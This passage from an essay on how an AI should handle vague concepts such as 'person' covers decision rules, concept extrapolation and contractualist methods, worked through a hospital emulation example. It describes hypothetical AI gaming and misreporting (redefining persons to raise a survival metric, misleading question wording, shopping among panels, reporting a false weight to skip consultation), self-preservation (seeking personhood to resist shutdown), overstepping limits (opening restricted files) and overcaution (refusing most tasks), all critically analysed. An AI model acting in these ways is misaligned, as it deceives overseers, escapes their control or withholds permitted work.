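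Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that sentience can't be what makes something a person. They imagine an AI that has both powers but no feelings, and then receives an upgrade that gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns something with the moral standing of a chair into a full citizen, which they find absurd. A defender of sentience could answer that before the upgrade nothing could go well or badly *for* the AI, so a small change in its abilities could make a large moral difference. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that people owe one another more than pleasant experiences, since a citizen who loses her vote has a complaint even if she never feels any worse for it.

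They see four possible responses to artificial persons:

- Add sentience to Rawls's definition, so that AI systems without feelings don't qualify.
- Give up his definition for one that relies on more controversial claims about minds.
- Accept such systems as persons on the same terms as human beings.
- Accept them as persons, but work out afresh what persons of such different kinds owe each other.

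Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last response, though Lazar once defended the second. Rules for human citizens don't fit an artificial person, which might copy itself, merge with its copies or return to an earlier backup. Like the bundle proposed by Leibo and colleagues, this response gives different persons different rights. But Leibo and colleagues have a society choose the rights for its own purposes, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the person has claims of its own that the society has to answer.

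### What part an AI may take

The least risky way for an AI to contribute to such a revision is to list the options. It could show a committee of legislators ten possible definitions of "legal person", with the effect of each on companies, embryos, animals and AI systems. Alabama's judges might have found it useful to see the likely effect on fertility clinics. Leaving options off the list can still steer people, but others can add them, and two systems from competing developers could check each other's lists.

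If an AI also proposes a revision, the quality of its judgment matters more. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested this with 20 concepts, including "friend", "expert" and "weed". One copy of a language model looked for a counterexample to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. After 50 rounds with a mixture of three models, added special cases had lengthened the average definition from 11 words to 95, but its rated accuracy had stopped improving after about two rounds.

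The models also found flaws in definitions where people didn't. Of 60 sampled counterexamples, five human judges accepted an average of 32 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 percent. For example, it accepted children's make-believe as a counterexample to a definition that required games to have rules, and appealed to psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people said make-believe without rules isn't a game. Claude Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and the other models are older, so current systems may do better. But an AI with this tendency would tell people too often that their concepts need repair.

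Acting on its own revision is the most dangerous thing an AI could do. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI for the share of persons who survive treatment. Of 100 patients, 10 die, including 8 of the 20 with severe dementia. If the AI decides that people with severe dementia are no longer persons, its survival rate rises from 90 percent to 97.5 percent, although nobody lives longer. The AI might even have a respectable argument, since some philosophers think that being a person requires memory and plans for the future.

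The AI could gain from widening the concept too. If AI systems counted as persons, it might be able to keep its earnings or go to court to stop someone from switching it off. It needn't be selfish to want this, since an AI can pursue almost any goal more effectively while it is running and has money. So an AI is badly placed to decide who is a person, much like a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court.

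However, people also have a stake in the answer. A developer that sells an AI's work would lose money if the AI could refuse to work, and might save money if people harmed by the AI had to sue it instead of the company. Everyone who uses AI benefits from treating it as property. And excluding AI from the discussion because it isn't a person assumes an answer to the question being discussed. Slaveholders' courts often refused to hear slaves testify against white people, which kept out the people with the most to say about slavery. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't equate AI systems with the victims of such exclusions, but they warn against requiring the excluded to prove that they belong while denying them any way to prove it.

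In court, someone with a stake in a case can usually give evidence and argue their side, but they can't also be the judge. An AI could likewise explain why it thinks a definition is mistaken, as long as people know that the argument comes from an AI and who trained it. Its testimony about itself deserves little weight on its own, because a developer can train a system to insist that it is a person or to deny it. Its behavior over a long period would be better evidence, for example whether it keeps to fair terms when breaking them would benefit it. People would still make the decision. They aren't neutral either, but they can at least decide in public and exclude anyone whose income depends on the answer.

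## Acting while the meaning is unsettled

Public decisions about a concept are slow, as the unfinished attempt to redraft the American definition of death showed. An AI may have to act before anyone with authority has chosen among a word's admissible readings.

Suppose a hospital emulated a dying patient's brain on its computers. The patient's body has since died, but the emulation is still running, and the AI that manages the computers has to decide whether to delete it. The emulation is a person on some admissible readings of "person" but not on others. If it isn't a person, deleting it frees the computers for other work, which scores +10. If it is, deleting it kills someone, which scores −100. Keeping it scores 0. The AI gives the readings on which the emulation is a person a total weight of 0.3. It can also consult people before deciding, which subtracts 1 from the score.

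### Three rules

Let uᵢ(a) be the value of action a on reading i, wᵢ the weight of that reading, and c the value lost by consulting. The weights add up to 1.

The most cautious rule is to act only if every reading permits it:

do a only if, for every i, reading i permits a

This rules out deleting the emulation, because some readings count that as killing a person. It allows the AI to keep the emulation if no reading forbids wasting the machines.

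Another rule is to weight the readings and choose the action with the highest expected value:

choose the a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

Deleting scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23 and keeping scores 0, so the AI keeps the emulation.

The third rule is to consult people if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

consult if Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ uᵢ(a) − maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a) > c

The first sum is the value the AI can expect if it learns the correct reading before it acts. The second is the most it can expect if it acts now. If the AI knew the correct reading, it would delete the emulation in the 70 percent of cases where the emulation isn't a person and keep it in the rest, which is worth 7 on average. Acting now is worth 0 at best, so learning the reading first gains 7. Subtracting 1 for the consultation leaves a score of 6.

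Consulting remains the best choice for any weight on "person" between 1 and 90 percent. The AI does better to delete the emulation without asking if the weight is lower, and to keep it without asking if the weight is higher. If the gain and the loss were a tenth as large, the answer would be worth only 0.7, which is less than the AI would lose by asking.

These figures assume that the people consulted always answer correctly. If they are wrong 10 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, the score for consulting falls from 6 to 2.3. If they are wrong more than about 16 percent of the time, the AI should keep the emulation without asking.

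### When there is no fact to find

People could know everything about the computer and the patient and still have no answer about the emulation's status, which the discussion so far has treated as an undiscovered fact. In a 1902 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to indeterminate habits of language, not to ignorance.

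Robert Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) gives the example of someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. If they can't remember what they said, they can ask the other guests. But suppose they remember every word, and it was a borderline case of a promise because the words were ambiguous and they were fairly drunk. It then seems out of place to look for evidence, or to hope that it will turn out not to have been a promise.

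The weights also lose their usual meaning. In an earlier paper, *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams (2013) imagines an entirely selfish man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and a small investment by Alpha now would make Omega rich. In one version, Alpha has a 50 percent chance of surviving as Omega. By Williams's figures, investing has an expected value of 0 and refusing has an expected value of −40, so Alpha should invest. In the other version, the machine changes Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether he is Omega. The outcomes have the same values as before, but Alpha has no chances to weight them by.

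Likewise, if there is no fact about whether the emulation is a person, the 0.3 isn't a probability. It might be the share of admissible readings of "person" that include the emulation, but nobody will ever discover that one of those readings was correct.

This undermines the score of 6 for consulting, which assumed that the panel would say "not a person" exactly when that was true. Without a fact to discover, the panel can only make a decision. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of deciding that the emulation isn't a person, in which case the AI deletes it. On the readings that count the emulation as a person, consulting then has a 70 percent chance of killing someone and scores −71, while keeping the emulation scores 0. On the other readings, consulting scores 6 and deleting at once scores 10. So every reading ranks some other option above consulting.

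Williams discusses a puzzle of the same form, which he credits to Adam Elga. Someone offers Alpha a little money to put off his decision for five minutes. If Alpha will choose at random after the wait, each reading tells him to turn down what looks like free money and act now. Williams thinks Alpha should take the money, and suggests that he could plan now what he will do later. A hospital could similarly announce in advance how it will treat emulations, instead of leaving each case to whatever a panel happens to decide.

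Consulting can still be worthwhile even if there is no fact about personhood. The AI may learn other facts, such as what the patient agreed to before the scan or what the emulation wants now. A public decision also lets people plan, and gives those affected someone to hold responsible. The formula for the third rule doesn't measure these benefits.

### Whether the concept or the world is unsettled

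Philosophers disagree about whether borderline moral cases lack an answer. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* sets out three explanations of such cases. On the *epistemic* view, every word has a sharp boundary, but people can't know where it lies. On the *semantic* view, people have never settled exactly what a vague word means. On the *metaphysical* view, the world itself is unsettled, so even someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language would find no boundary.

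Each has consequences for the AI.

| Status of the emulation | What the 0.3 is | What consulting does |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fact, and people can discover it | A probability | Reveals the fact, so it scores 6 |
| There is a fact, but nobody can discover it | A probability | Reveals nothing, so keeping at 0 is better |
| There is no fact | A share of readings or a degree of truth | Makes a decision |

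Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemic view of moral vagueness. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, points out that this view implies there are moral facts nobody can know, so they can't guide anyone's actions. It also implies that tiny differences can decide whether an act is wrong. If enough pleasure can make up for a broken toe, some exact number of milliseconds of pleasure must be just enough. Dougherty concludes that the line between permissible and impermissible would then matter less than people usually think.

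The semantic view fits many ordinary words better. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) gives the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose colour is somewhere between orange and red. People don't worry about whether it is really red, because once they know how it looks, the only question left is about language. But they do worry about borderline moral cases. In another of the paper's examples, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds.

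It would be strange to answer Darryl by studying how people talk. As Dougherty recounts, Schoenfield asks whether a linguistic anthropologist could resolve someone's moral dilemma by reporting that the community's conventions apply "wrong" to the act. She concludes that if moral truths exist independently of what people think, moral vagueness must be in the world itself. Someone who can't believe that the world itself is vague could take her argument as a reason to reject that kind of moral realism.

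If she is right, a legislature could settle whether the word "person" covers emulations without settling whether it is wrong to delete one. An AI that only has to record who is legally a person could then rely on the statute, but an AI that has to decide whether deleting an emulation is killing would still face a borderline case.

### Choosing without a fact

Some philosophers change the logic of borderline cases. A borderline claim is neither true nor false on a gap theory, both true and false on a glut theory, and partly true on a degree theory. Williams shows how much the choice matters using the example of a bower bird that values blue things. The bird can make one object that is clearly blue or two that are borderline. If it counts only objects that are truly blue, the two borderline objects are worth 0 on the gap theory, 2 on the glut theory, and, if each is blue to degree 0.6, 1.2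 on the degree theory.

We can score the deletion in the same way, by adding 10 if it is true that the emulation isn't a person and subtracting 100 if it is true that it is one. The gap theory gives 0 because neither claim is true, so deleting and keeping score the same. The glut theory gives −90 because both claims are true. If "person" is true of the emulation to degree 0.3, the degree theory gives −23, which is the same as the expected value, although degrees of truth aren't probabilities.

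Williams thinks the degree theory does best of the three. Suppose someone has promised to bring the bird something blue and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. They should obviously bring the spoon. The degree theory explains why, but the most workable versions of the other two theories permit either object.

Williams also develops an approach that keeps ordinary logic and lets people do anything that isn't *determinately* wrong. This is much more permissive than the first rule, because an action is allowed if even one admissible reading permits it. He argues that nobody could condemn such an action without taking a side on the unsettled question. But he adds that a good person avoids relying on an arbitrary judgment where possible, and so prefers an option that is clearly permissible. If keeping the emulation is clearly permissible, both approaches would have the AI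 keep it. They differ when no option is clearly permissible. The first rule then forbids every option, while Williams tells the agent to make up its mind.

Making up one's mind in this sense means committing to treat similar cases the same way later. Suppose the AI spends 5 on moving the emulation to safer machines because it may be a person, then deletes it a week later because it may not be. Doing both is a mistake on either reading of "person", because the hospital has killed a person if the emulation is one and wasted 5 if it is not.

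In the 2013 paper, Williams suggested choosing an option at random, with each option's probability equal to the share of readings that favour it. This seems unsuitable for the hospital. The emulation would have a 70 percent chance of being deleted even if the possible loss were a million instead of 100, because the rule depends on which readings favour an action, but not on how strongly they favour it.

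### Noticing that a concept has split

An AI can apply these rules only if it notices that the meaning is unsettled. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for the problem that arises when a concept works well in one model of the world, but a more detailed model replaces it with several things that no longer occur together. In *“Generalised” models*, he gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. The man's loyalties were strong but underdefined. He did not need to rank them while Yugoslavia existed, but its break-up would have forced him to choose.

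*Technical model refinement formalism*, an early attempt to make this precise that later work has mostly superseded, defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. An ontological crisis is an extreme case, in which the new features include nothing like the old ones. Armstrong is more interested in the step from one imperfect model to the next, and in how an AI should extend its goals across that step. He calls this *concept extrapolation*. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, it only has to handle the next unclear case. As an algorithm, it goes roughly like this:

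1. Find several features, f₁, f₂ and so on, that each classify all the known cases correctly but differ as much as possible elsewhere.
2. Apply all of them to each new case x.
3. If they agree about x, act on their shared verdict.
4. If they disagree, choose an action that is acceptable on all of them, or ask.

Suppose the hospital's AI learned "person" from the records of ordinary patients. All of them had a living human body and a mental life, so either feature predicts the labels perfectly. An AI that learned only the first feature would delete the emulation, while one that kept both would find that they classify the emulation differently and would stop.

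The best-known test used CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so agents could score well either by looking for the coin or by running to the end. When researchers moved the coin, ordinary agents often ran past it. In 2023 Armstrong and his colleagues reported that an agent using concept extrapolation got the coin more often, without any new rewards in the changed levels. This is now an old result about a small game. It also tested only the easier half of the problem, because the designers of CoinRun knew they wanted the coin, while the designers of the hospital's AI may not know what they want for emulations. People can correct an AI when only the AI is confused, but if they are confused too, more feedback from them may only reflect their confusion.

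The method also can't detect every split. If the AI considers only whether a patient has a body and a mental life, it will see no problem with a patient who has both but lacks a third feature, such as any memory of an earlier life.

### Cheap stand-ins for an agreement

When an AI finds an unclear case, it could ask everyone affected to negotiate, but it can't do this hundreds of times a day. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI make most decisions using less demanding substitutes for negotiation and save its effort for the rest.

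The method that takes the least effort is to follow a rule, such as a ban on noise after 10 p.m. The AI could also imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people involved. Bringing real people together takes the most effort. Levine and colleagues treat a rule as the saved result of earlier bargaining, so an AI can depart from it when the reason for it doesn't apply. For example, the ban on noise no longer serves its purpose if all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party.

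They measure the benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying together the gains Δuᵢ(x) of all the people affected. The AI then chooses the method m that maximises

E[∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to and C is the cost of using the method. As with the third rule, the AI should deliberate more only if a better decision is worth the extra effort.

Levine and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. For example, an assistant needs one number from an absent colleague's restricted file to win a $1 million grant. In the other half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small gain. When told to follow rules, the models wrote little and did well on the harmful cases but poorly on the beneficial ones. When told to simulate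 a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most. When told to choose between the two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they fell in between on both accuracy and length.

The accuracy scores are weak evidence of good judgment. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and they gave the models the same standard in the instructions for simulated negotiation. In every case of the first kind, the correct answer was to break the rule. An assistant that overgeneralized from these cases might open restricted files whenever it could imagine their owner agreeing. The models are also old now, and Levine and colleagues say future tests need a wider range of cases.

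The method also can't settle what to do with the emulation, because the AI has to decide whose gains to include before it can multiply them. If the AI includes the emulation in the negotiation, the emulation will refuse a deal that ends its existence. If the AI leaves it out, the hospital and its other patients can agree to delete it. A cautious AI could include anyone who counts as a person on some admissible reading, but that choice comes from the first rule, not from the negotiation.

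### What caution costs

An AI that acts only when every admissible reading of its values permits the action can end up refusing a lot of useful work. If a typical task involves 20 vague words, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of an admissible reading that forbids the task, the AI would refuse 64 percent of its tasks. It might also find that every option is forbidden. If the hospital needs the emulation's machines to save another patient, deleting the emulation may kill one person and keeping it may let another die. Williams points out that "do neither" is useless advice to someone who has to do one or the other.

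The AI can often avoid this by looking for a reversible action. It could pause the emulation, store a copy and give the machines to the other patient. In the original example, suppose that pausing is worth +8 if the emulation isn't a person and −5 if it is. Pausing is then at most 5 worse than the best option on either reading, compared with 10 for keeping and 100 for deleting. This comparison doesn't use the weight of 0.3, so it works whether or not there is a fact to discover. But an indefinite pause is hard to tell from a deletion, so the hospital needs a deadline for reviewing it.

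Some decisions can't wait, so someone has to choose a default in advance. Unanimity seems a sensible default for rare acts that can't be undone, because the AI gives up little by refusing them. A robot minding Darryl's daughter also gives up little if it looks away for no longer than the strictest reading allows. For everyday tasks with small stakes, it is better to weight the readings by their support, even if the weights are rough.

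### Who writes the question

An AI that consults people also decides what to ask them, and the surveys on consent showed that wording can change the answer. A hospital's AI could ask a panel whether it may "remove an inactive patient file" or whether it may "end a patient's life". If the AI gains from deleting the emulation, it has a reason to prefer the first wording, which is misleading because the emulation is running.

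The AI could also keep asking different panels until one approves. If each panel has an independent 30 percent chance of approving the deletion, an AI that asks five panels has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one approval. If there were a fact to discover, the other panels' refusals would be evidence against deletion. But where the panels are only making a decision, the AI could present the latest answer as the one that counts.

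To prevent this, someone with no stake in the answer should write the question before the case comes up, and the AI should have to accept the first panel's decision unless the facts change. The panel should see the case described both as the deletion of a program and as the death of a patient. If its answer depends on the description, the AI should treat the matter as unsettled.

If the AI sets the weights itself, it can avoid the panel, because the third rule lets it delete the emulation without asking anyone when the weight on "person" is below 1 percent. An AI that would be worse off asking the panel therefore has a reason to report 0.9 percent when its real estimate is 3 percent. The hospital can guard against this by requiring consultation before any deletion of an emulated patient, whatever weight the AI reports.
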